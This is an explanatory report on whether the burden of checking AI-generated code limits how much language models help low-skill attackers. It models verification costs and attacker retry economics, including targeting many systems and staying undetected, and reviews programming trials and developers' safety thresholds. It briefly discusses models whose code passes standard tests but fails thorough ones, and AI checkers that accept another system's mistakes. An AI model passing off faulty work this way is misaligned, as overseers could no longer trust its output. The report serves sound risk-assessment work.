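# Does the cost of checking generated code limit what AI gives low-skill attackers?

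## What verification burden and uplift mean

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code quickly and cheaply. Professional programmers and people who have never learned to program both rely on them. Developers and governments worry that malicious people with little training could use them to attack computer systems, which has usually taken years of practice. But generated code is often faulty. Someone has to test it, fix it and adapt it to the system where it will run, and people with little skill are poorly equipped to do any of this. People disagree about how much this reduces the help a model gives, partly because they measure different things.

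### One script, two users

In a harmless example, a marketing manager who cannot program and a software engineer each ask a model how much a television company's sales would rise if it picked the best price between $800 and $1,200. Both receive the same script, which runs without an error message but prints the wrong figure because it tried only one price, $1,000. Virk and Liu (2025) used this task and this fault in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, a study in which they asked marketing and sales professionals to find the shortcomings in generated analyses.

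Someone must first notice that the figure is wrong. This is *checking*, and it takes some idea of what a right answer would look like. The engineer can open the script and see that it contains only one price. The manager cannot read the script, but a plain description of what it did might be enough, since it takes no statistics to see that one price is not a range. Checking sometimes depends on a skill other than programming. In another of Virk and Liu's tasks, the model's explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and the manager should be better than the engineer at noticing that.

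The next step is *debugging*, which means finding the cause of the fault and removing it. Here the engineer's advantage is larger, because she can follow the calculation line by line. The manager can describe the symptom to the model and ask for another version, which programmers call reprompting, but then he has to check a new script that he cannot read either. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a study of how people with different levels of experience test generated code, treats reprompting as a distinct habit and separately examines how far people give up on debugging because they do not understand the code.

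A correct script may still not work where it is needed. The company's real sales file has missing weeks and oddly named columns, and head office wants the forecast to feed another program. *Integrating* means making the code work in such surroundings, which requires knowing them. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of programmers who build software by talking to a model, describes experts comparing new code with other parts of the project and with outside documentation. An attacker's surroundings include the victim's system, which he may know very little about.

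The *verification burden* is the time and skill that all three jobs require, plus the faults they miss. It includes missed faults because time alone can understate the burden. A manager who accepts the faulty figure at a glance spends only a few seconds checking it, but the company later sets the wrong price as a result.

### Faults that give no sign

The television script contains a *silent failure*, a fault that gives no visible sign when the code runs, so noticing it takes knowledge. By contrast, if the model invents the name of a function that does not exist, the program stops with an error message, and even the manager can see that something is wrong. Virk and Liu call this an implementation flaw and distinguish it from flaws in the approach, such as testing one price. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey on AI-assisted software development, lists running the code and looking at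 its output separately from tracing its logic in one's head. Anybody can run the code and see it crash, but only a person who already has a fair idea of the right sales figure can spot a wrong one in the output.

*Self-checking tasks* are at the other extreme, because anyone can see at once whether they have succeeded. The standard example is the *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF), a security exercise in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the "flag", and submit it for points. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives this clear criterion of success as one reason CTFs have become the usual test of what models can do in security. The criterion also removes much of the checking. Beginners still have to debug, but they know whether they have found the flag, so they never mistake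 a wrong answer for a right one.

Real attacks include some steps that are easy to check and others that are not. An intruder sees immediately whether he has got into an account. He may find out too late whether the owner has noticed him, or whether a tool that worked on his own machine also works on the victim's. CTF results therefore probably understate the verification burden in real attacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, adds two reservations about these results. Evaluators tell the model exactly what to look for, while an attacker works in ambiguous conditions, and the model may have seen published solutions to the challenges during training.

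Who does the checking also depends on the kind of system. A *chat assistant* answers in text and leaves the user to run and test the code. An *agent* runs commands itself, reads the results and tries again, a cycle Tang and colleagues describe as plan, act and observe. The agent therefore takes over much of the debugging from the user. It can use an error message or a recovered flag to guide its next attempt. It has less to go on with the television script, which ran and produced a number. That fault survives unless the agent rereads its code against the original question or writes a suitable test, which a capable agent may well do. Virk and Liu used a small version of this loop, having a model revise its code until it ran without execution errors, and flaws in the approach remained for their participants to look for.

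### Uplift as a comparison

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with a model than they would with other available resources. If a beginner completes a task with a model's help, that success counts as uplift only to the extent that they would have fallen short with a search engine, a manual or a ready-made tool.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine and manuals. If they also have a model and an expert who finds and fixes every fault in the code, 60 complete it. If they have the model but must check the code themselves, 35 do. The *gross uplift*, which assumes that someone finds and fixes every fault, is 40 percentage points. The *net uplift*, which accounts for the users' actual checking and repair and the faults they miss, is 15 points. The verification burden accounts for the 25-point difference, which a formal model can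 break down further.

Researchers compare a group that has access to a model with a group that doesn't, because the same person can't do a task for the first time twice. If people chose their own group, the more motivated and technically confident might choose the model, and their success would be mistaken for the model's effect. A randomised controlled trial therefore assigns access at random, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials from benchmarks, which score a model's output against a fixed test set and have no human subjects.

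Random assignment decides who has access to the model, and people then use it well, badly or not at all. An "intention to treat" analysis compares everyone by assigned group, including those who gave up on the model's code. This is useful for studying verification because participants who must make the code work themselves also bear the burden of checking it, so the difference between the groups is the net uplift. An evaluation that scores only the model's output omits that burden. The weakest kind is the *raw-output count*, which scores responses given or code produced without testing whether a person could make them work. Such a count can overstate even gross uplift, since some faulty code can't be repaired.

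A trial can understate how useful a model is if people in the control group also use AI. They normally have ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they may turn to commercial chatbots after hours, especially if the researchers pay bonuses for performance. Papers also disagree about what a trial should deliver. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict statistical standard for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies, arguing that the context varies too much, and recommends a rich description of how people work with the system. Studying verification seems to require both approaches, because statistics can establish how large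 an effect is, but somebody has to watch the participants to learn whether they failed at checking or at something else.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the word "uplift" presumes an improvement. The neutral term is "treatment effect". The objection is fair, because net uplift can be zero or negative if people lose at least as much time to bad code as they save.

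### What can go up

A model can raise several measures of performance, and they need not rise together. The simplest is the completion rate, the share of people who finish. For attacks, it matters whether a study measures completion of single steps or *end-to-end completion*, which means finishing every step in a chain of tasks. A person with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps will finish the whole chain only about a third of the time if the steps are independent. Often they are not, because an unnoticed fault in an early step spoils the later ones.

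Time saved is a second measure, and it suits experts better than beginners. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that novices may use these tools to attempt work beyond their abilities, while experienced programmers save time on work they could do anyway. Someone who could never have finished alone has no earlier time to compare with. Quality also matters, because code that works once on a test machine is less useful than code that works reliably elsewhere.

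Uplift can also mean an increase in the number of people able to attempt an attack. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes the risk as a possible large increase in the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. A trial with a fixed set of volunteers can easily miss this effect, because it recruits people who have already agreed to try.

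Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine most of these measures in one scheme. They estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack from four factors: how many people attempt it, how often each of them tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. They call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", a larger number of attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims "target uplift". Poor checking mainly lowers the chance of success, and more attempts can make up for that. An attacker who fails nine times in ten but tries ten times as often breaks in as many times as one who never fails, provided that failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker.

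### Four claims and a rival

A *novice* is a person with little or no training in the task, though studies set different cutoffs. A *low-skill attacker*, formerly called a "script kiddie", is a malicious actor who could not write or adapt the needed tools unaided. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes such people as having depended on malicious code prepared by more skilled programmers. Novices in a trial are an imperfect substitute for low-skill attackers because volunteers don't have a criminal's motives or weeks to work on an attack.

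The idea that checking limits what such people gain contains at least four separate claims:

1. The verification burden cancels novices' uplift.
2. The burden reduces their uplift without cancelling it.
3. The burden costs novices more than it costs experts.
4. The burden lasts as models improve.

Each claim needs different evidence. A trial in which novices with a model do no better than novices without one is consistent with cancellation but does not establish it, because the model may have produced nothing useful, leaving no gross uplift to cancel. Establishing cancellation would also require showing that a competent user could have made the same output work. Partial reduction requires a net uplift above zero but below the gross uplift. To test whether novices lose more of the uplift to checking, a study must include experts and compare the two groups' losses. Repeated tests on newer systems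 could show whether the burden lasts. Better models could shrink it by making fewer mistakes, or agents could take over the checking. It could also persist in another form if people come to trust better models with harder tasks and the remaining faults produce no visible errors.

The opposing hypothesis, *skill levelling*, is that weaker performers gain more from a tool than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them. Novices have the most to gain because experts already know most of what the model could tell them. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, their report on a trial for the research organisation RAND.

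Skill levelling, where a model helps novices more than experts, can occur even when novices lose more to checking. The novices in the earlier invented example had a gross uplift of 40 points, a burden of 25 and a net uplift of 15. If 70 out of 100 experts complete the same task without a model, 82 with a model and perfect checking, and 80 with a model and their own checking, their gross uplift is 12 points, their burden is 2 and their net uplift is 10. The novices lose far more to checking but still have the larger net uplift. If their burden were 35 points, their net uplift would be 5, and the experts would gain more. A study that reports only which group improved more therefore doesn't show how much either group lost to checking.

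The difficulty of the task and the way uplift is measured can also determine whether novices or experts appear to gain more. On an easy task, most experts succeed without help and have no room to improve, so novices will appear to gain more. On a very hard task, novices may fail even with help, leaving only experts able to gain. The comparison also depends on whether gains are relative or absolute. A rise from 5 to 15 per cent triples a novice's success rate, but an expert who goes from 60 to 80 per cent gains twice as many percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for biological threats. States may receive less relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and equipment.

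### Why the answer matters

AI developers set safeguards partly according to how much a model helps people who could not otherwise carry out attacks. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds, the levels of capability at which stricter measures apply, mostly cover variations on two themes: substantial help to people with limited expertise, and attacks that a system carries out entirely by itself. The burden of checking code is directly relevant to the first theme but hardly matters for the second, because no user does the checking in an autonomous attack.

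Companies word their thresholds differently. In the Forum's list, accurate as of January 2026, Microsoft's "high" level refers to "meaningful uplift" for an actor of low to medium skill. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled actor with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. OpenAI's "high" level depends on removing bottlenecks to larger operations and does not mention the user's skill. That entry may soon be outdated, since OpenAI was rewriting the underlying document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI. Once a model reaches Google's critical level for cyber misuse, an internal body must accept the remaining risk before any external release, based on a "safety case", a structured argument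 that the safeguards are sufficient.

This wording doesn't specify how much checking the user can do. The Forum counts "troubleshooting guidance" among the kinds of help that can take a model over a threshold, so a model may help with the checking as well as create the need for it. The Forum also concedes that there is no agreed definition of "significant" uplift. A developer that mistakes gross uplift for net uplift may restrict a model that low-skill attackers could not have used, which would deprive defenders of a tool. It may also release a model with too little protection if it assumes that attackers must still do checking that agents now do for them.

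Governments also have to choose how to measure uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already refers to frontier safety laws in the relevant jurisdictions, and Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to make developers report the uplift their models provide. Such a rule would have to specify whose uplift it means, over what baseline, and whether the user checks the generated code.

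## A cost model of checking generated code

A small model can separate the parts of the verification burden and show how each affects experts and novices. It treats a project as a series of parts, such as a script that reads a file or one that sends a message. For each part, the user asks a language model for code, checks it and repairs any fault they notice. Five quantities describe this work:

- *g* is the time it takes to generate the code.
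- *v* is the time the user spends checking it.
- *p* is the chance that the first output works.
- *d* is the chance that the user notices a fault if there is one.
- *r* is the time it takes to repair a fault.

The user always spends *g* and *v*. Repair takes extra time only if the code is faulty, which has probability 1 − *p*, and the user notices. The expected time for one part is therefore

*g* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*dr*

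A part can end up working in two ways. The code may be right from the start, or it may be faulty and the user may notice and repair it. If users always repair the faults they notice, the chance of a working part is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The remaining probability, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), is the chance of a missed fault. Missed faults lower the second figure, but they also lower the first because they add no repair time.

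### An expert and a novice

The following numbers are illustrative. An expert and a novice use the same language model, which takes 5 minutes to generate a part of a program and gets it right 60% of the time. They differ in how well they write code by hand, check the model's code and repair its errors.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Time per part by hand | 60 min | 600 min |
| Chance that a part made by hand works | 0.98 | 0.50 |
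| Checking time (*v*) | 15 min | 60 min |
| Chance of noticing a fault (*d*) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Repair time (*r*) | 30 min | 300 min |
| **Expected time per part with the model** | 31.4 min | 125 min |
| **Chance that a part works with the model** | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| **All five parts work: by hand** | 90% | 3% |
| **All five parts work: with the model** | 90% | 33% |
| **All five parts work: with the model and perfect checking** | 100% | 100% |

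The expert's expected time is 5 + 15 + 0.4 × 0.95 × 30, or 31.4 minutes. The novice's is 5 + 60 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 300, or 125 minutes, of which 120 go to checking and repair. The expert ends up with a working part 98% of the time and the novice 80% of the time. If a project has five independent parts that must all work, the expert succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and the novice about 33% (0.80⁵).

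With perfect checking, both would always finish. The checking burden therefore lowers the novice's completion rate by 67 percentage points, to 33%, and the expert's by 10, to 90%. But the novice would have finished only 3% of the time by hand, so he still gains 30 points. The expert would also have finished 90% of the time by hand, but with AI she takes about half as long. The novice again has both the heavier burden and the larger uplift, because he can do so much less by hand.

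This result depends on the chosen numbers. Let *h* be the chance that a part works when the user makes it by hand. The model improves reliability only if *p* + (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *h*. The novice's *h* is 0.5 and the model's *p* is 0.6, so his reliability improves even if he misses every fault. Careless checking would hurt the expert more. If she noticed only 80% of faults, her completion rate would fall from 90% to 66%, which is lower than if she wrote the code herself.

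The burden of checking would cancel the novice's uplift only if the model were worse at writing the code than he is. If it got only 30% of parts right and he noticed 29% of the faults, he would do about as well as by hand, although perfect checking would still let him finish every time. Checking is therefore most likely to cancel the uplift on tasks where the model usually fails silently.

Faster generation barely helps a novice who checks everything, since it can save him at most 5 of his 125 minutes. A more accurate model helps him much more. If *p* rises to 0.9 and he still notices half the faults, he finishes 77% of the time. Better models may leave subtler faults, but even if he noticed only one in five, he would finish 66% of the time. Checking becomes as much of a burden as before if he uses the better model for harder work, on which it again gets only 60% right.

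The example favors the novice by assuming that he can repair every fault he notices. If half his repairs fail, the chance that each part works drops to 0.70 and his completion rate drops to 17%. The five parts may also fail to work together, even if each works separately.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes a similar measure for companies, the "Verification Tax", which compares the cost of checking, review, security and rework with the cost of generation. If cost is counted in minutes, the tax would be about 5 for the expert and 24 for the novice. A novice who checked nothing would have a tax of zero and a completion rate of 8%, so a low tax may mean only that people skipped the checks. Measured reviewer costs at software companies can replace the invented figures for professionals, but they are little help in estimating what a beginner would miss.

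### Trying again

People who fail can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The novice's *s* for the whole project is 0.33, so he has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If he worked by hand, that chance would be only 9%, and each attempt would take 50 hours instead of about ten.

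Researchers often score code-writing models in a similar way, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* outputs is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the usual formula for estimating pass@k assumes each output is an independent draw from the model.

The novice also has to be able to tell which attempt succeeded, or he has no way to choose among his three versions of the project. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much this matters, using records of a small language model that tried 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the model's most common answer was right on only 45%. Someone who had no reliable check and took the most common answer would therefore have been wrong on nearly half the problems that the model had solved at least once.

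Often a user can see some faults but not others. The novice might then give up on repairs and keep asking for new code until he finds nothing wrong with it. He accepts all the working code and half the faulty code, so the share of accepted parts that work is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

For him this is 75%. He now spends about 81 minutes on each part instead of 125, but his chance of finishing the project falls from 33% to 24%. Being more patient wouldn't raise the 75%, because he always stops at the first version that looks right to him.

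Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling with automated tests as the checker. They collected programs that passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and then ran more thorough tests on them. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited tries could not match a single try by a strong one. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed the standard tests, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero. The models in the study are now old, but the ceiling comes from faults that pass the check, so it applies to any model that still makes them.

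The other condition, independence, fails when every attempt at a project has the same error and the novice can't find it. Suppose that in half his projects the model always makes an error that he can never find, and that he succeeds in 66% of attempts at the other half. His average success rate is still 33%, but three attempts now give him a 48% chance of success instead of 70%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. After three failures, the chance that his project is one he can't complete has risen from 50% to 96%.

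Bay and Yearick prove that the simple retry formula overstates how often people will succeed whenever the chance of success varies from problem to problem. In the records they studied, repeated attempts at the same problem were almost independent, but the problems differed so much in difficulty that failures clustered on the hard ones. A human checker probably makes this clustering worse, because a novice has the same gaps in knowledge on every attempt.

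The attacker could switch to a different language model, but its errors may be similar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around that model's average, but the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors, more often among accurate models and models from the same developer. The 2026 paper found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Neither result comes from debugging. Running a program exposes some faults whichever model wrote it, so the correlation for code could be lower.

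### How good an attack tool has to be

How much a missed fault matters to an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examines the common argument that attackers need only one success. He writes that failure usually has minor consequences for attackers unless it alerts the defenders or reveals the attackers' techniques or infrastructure.

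A failed attack matters least when the attacker has many possible targets. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) notes that an attack that fails against one system may succeed against another. If an attack works on one target in a hundred, an attacker who tries 500 targets has a 99% chance of at least one success. But more targets help only when the cause of failure varies between them, as with different software versions. A tool with a fault in its own logic will fail against all 500.

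In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is worthwhile when its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. An attacker whose code is unreliable must also multiply the benefit by the chance that the code works. One way to combine cost and reliability is to divide the time a project takes by its chance of success, which gives the average work per success. With the AI model, this falls from 5.5 hours to 2.9 for the expert in the example, and from 1,600 hours to 32 for the novice. Nobody would take on an average of 1,600 hours of work per success, so in practice the novice would not have started without the AI model.

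Cheaper attempts can therefore bring in new attackers and new victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that attackers will use AI to target many organisations that were previously not worth their time. Murray and colleagues' "volume uplift" captures part of this effect, because it includes new attackers as well as extra attempts.

But an attacker who generates many attempts must also be able to run them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercrime communities take up AI tools, found almost no discussion of using them to scale up most existing forms of crime. It describes running automation at scale as a core criminal skill that began to emerge well before generative AI. A beginner without this skill may be unable to make the hundreds of attempts needed to compensate for poor code.

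Some attacks allow few attempts. Suppose that each failure has a probability *c* of ending the campaign, because the victim notices and shuts the attacker out. Even an attacker with unlimited patience then succeeds with probability

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

With an *s* of 0.33, the novice eventually succeeds 83% of the time if one in ten failures ends the campaign, 49% of the time if half of failures do, and 33% of the time if every failure does.

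Attackers who want to stay inside a system must meet an even higher standard because, as Lohn observes, they have to succeed many times. A tool with a 98% chance of going undetected each week has a 59% chance of lasting six months. At 80% a week, that chance is 0.3%. The faults that expose a tool are also hard for a novice to spot, because the tool may seem to work normally even after defenders have noticed it.

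A low-skill attacker should therefore gain most from a model in crude attacks on many targets and least in long, covert ones. This prediction comes from invented numbers and needs testing. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in attack-and-defence contests, criticises the wider claim that attackers can tolerate more failures than defenders for resting on risk modelling alone. It calls for experiments that gradually add realistic obstacles.

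### When nobody checks

The worked example covers one user and holds the cost of checking fixed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) examine what happens to a whole economy when generation gets cheaper but checking doesn't. In their theoretical model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on the checker's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to appear. That delay may be milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from compiling and years for a bad investment.

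Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating work will fall much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking depends on human experience, which can't grow as quickly as computing power. Experience may even decline, because automation removes the junior work through which people learn to judge results, and experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. The gap between what machines can do and what people can check then widens.

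Firms in the model automate a task when a machine costs less than a worker, and they check the result when checking costs less than they are willing to pay for safety. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms automate these tasks anyway because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the damage. The smaller the share of the damage a firm must pay for, the less it spends on checking, down to a bare minimum. Catalini and colleagues call this unverified deployment "privately rational". They sketch this part of the argument and leave the full derivation to a later version, so it is better read as a claim about incentives than as a forecast.

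They also doubt that firms can solve the problem by having one AI system check another. If both have the same blind spots, the checker will accept the other system's mistakes and people will trust the result more than they should. This concern is strongest where a checker only reads the code. Agents that run their code to check it get some evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

The argument seems at first to fit attackers even better than firms. An attacker bears little of the harm he causes, and harm to the victim may be his aim. He has little reason to check beforehand whether his tool will also spread to bystanders or destroy more than he intends. Catalini and colleagues' conclusion applies directly to this kind of fault, and it implies that cheap, unchecked tools could cause more collateral damage than carefully built ones.

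The argument applies less easily to faults that stop an attack from working. A firm can profit for a while from code that only looks right, since customers may take months to discover the problem. An attacker gets nothing from a tool that doesn't work, so he bears the full loss himself.

There are exceptions where looking right is enough. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes how this happens in science. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough effort to keep out many unreliable ones. AI has removed most of that effort, but every reader still has to check each paper from scratch. Low-effort authors can exploit any system that rewards plausible work, even if better AI is available to everyone else. A fraudulent email is similar because it only has to convince its reader. Likewise, a criminal can sell a faulty tool to a buyer who can't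 test it.

Attackers may still have a good reason to skip the checks, because the attack itself can serve as the test. In the example, a novice who neither checks nor repairs anything can generate all five parts in 25 minutes, but all five work only 8% of the time. If he can see whether the whole thing worked, and failures have no consequences for him, he can keep generating new versions until one succeeds. This takes him an average of 5.4 hours, compared with 32 hours if he checks and repairs each part, and slightly less than the 5.5 hours the expert needs by hand. The expert should keep checking, since her checks are quick and good enough to bring her average down to 2.9 hours.

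*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, finds that when verification costs much more than generation, the rate of genuine discoveries depends mainly on how many candidates people can verify. This result assumes that those people bear the cost of verifying every candidate. An attacker with many targets can instead use the targets' responses to see which candidates work.

The 5.4 hours exclude the time needed to launch each attempt, and they depend on conditions that many attacks don't meet. If the model always gets one of the five parts wrong, the novice will never succeed, however many versions he generates. If the first failure ends the campaign, his chance of success is 8% without checking and 33% with it, so he has to check the code, which is the work he is worst at.

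Defenders can influence how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails. He may be exposed, lose access or be arrested, and these risks give him a reason to check his code, just as legal liability gives a firm a reason to check in Catalini and colleagues' model. Better detection of failed attempts should therefore hurt low-skill attackers more than experts, who can easily check their tools beforehand. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* similarly argues that repeated disruption by the authorities, though often dismissed as whack-a-mole, adds enough cost and difficulty to keep cybercrime from growing further. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, however, predicts that AI will help attackers hide many of the clues that investigators use to identify them, which would make failure less risky and careful checking less necessary.

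## Controlled trials of ordinary programming

The figures in the cost model were invented, but researchers have timed and tested real programmers with and without AI. These trials involved ordinary programming rather than attacks, and few participants were beginners. The results still give some idea of how much work checking is for people who are good at it, and of what happens when people accept code they don't understand.

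### Experts in their own code

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They knew these projects well, having contributed to them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

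Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people meant that each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers affected the comparison less. The 246 completed tasks took about two hours each. When developers could use AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Claude models that were among the best at the time.

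Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, as 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They did have some sense of which tasks suited AI, because it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

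The researchers labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts. They also spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes two hours by hand and 143 minutes with AI, that would be about 13 minutes of review and cleanup and 6 minutes of waiting.

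Checking took more than those 13 minutes, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's generations, so much of the prompting and reviewing produced nothing they kept. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the code away and solved it by hand. Most of the developers said they read every line of generated code, and just over half said they often had to make major changes to it.

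Some of this work was integration. The developers said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work, and one compared the AI to a new contributor. AI also seemed to slow the developers more on tasks they already knew how to do, although the trial was too small to settle this. A developer who had never used a certain kind of automation script guessed that AI had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time in new projects or unfamiliar code.

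### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that these estimates of the time saved are too low.

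Its reason is that many of the people and tasks with the most to gain never entered the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 without. AI cuts her total time from 56 hours to 20. But if she submits the two long tasks, either one may be randomly assigned to be done without AI, and she would spend 20 hours on it instead of two. She therefore keeps them back, and the researchers see only the eight tasks on which AI makes no difference.

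One participant described doing almost exactly this, and 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

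The refusals don't prove the savings are large, since developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

Less experienced professionals seem to gain more from AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code got little or none. This is skill levelling, but the trials measured productivity by counting finished pieces of work, and Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise because people split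 the same work into smaller pieces. A junior developer at Microsoft can also check code far better than someone who has never programmed.

### Finishing without learning

Beginners might find generated code easier to check as they practise and learn to recognise faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people learn when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

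The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which develops Claude and supported the work through its fellowship programme. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The widest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but their explanation is plausible. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one.

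AI users were also more likely to finish. All 26 completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, 90% of those with AI finished both tasks, compared with 60% of those without it, partly because some in the second group struggled with basic Python. The researchers then added hints on basic Python to the main study. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI helped most where people lacked the basics, at least on tasks the model could solve by itself.

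Four participants let the assistant write everything. They took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code. They were the slowest group, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, 24%. A low-skill attacker would probably work in one of these two ways. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so the slower group may simply have contained weaker programmers.

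If Shen and Tamkin's result holds over months as well as over an hour, people who leave the coding to a model may finish many projects without getting much better at noticing faults. They would still depend on the model to find its own mistakes.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with an agent. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a noughts and crosses variant. Some students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

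Among the chatbot users, students who had done better on an earlier test of web programming built better games. Among the agent users, prior skill made no clear difference to the quality of the game, because nearly everyone did well, but it still predicted how well they understood the code. Students who built equally good games with an agent could therefore differ widely in their ability to check the code.

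The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete games. After the researchers adjusted for that, the former agent users did worse. Attackers can usually keep their agents, so this handicap would matter mainly when the agent gets stuck or they lose access to it. The game was also easy to check, since anyone can click on the squares and see whether the right player wins. The average student had been programming for more than five years, so the students were novices only compared with their classmates.

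### Repairs that do damage

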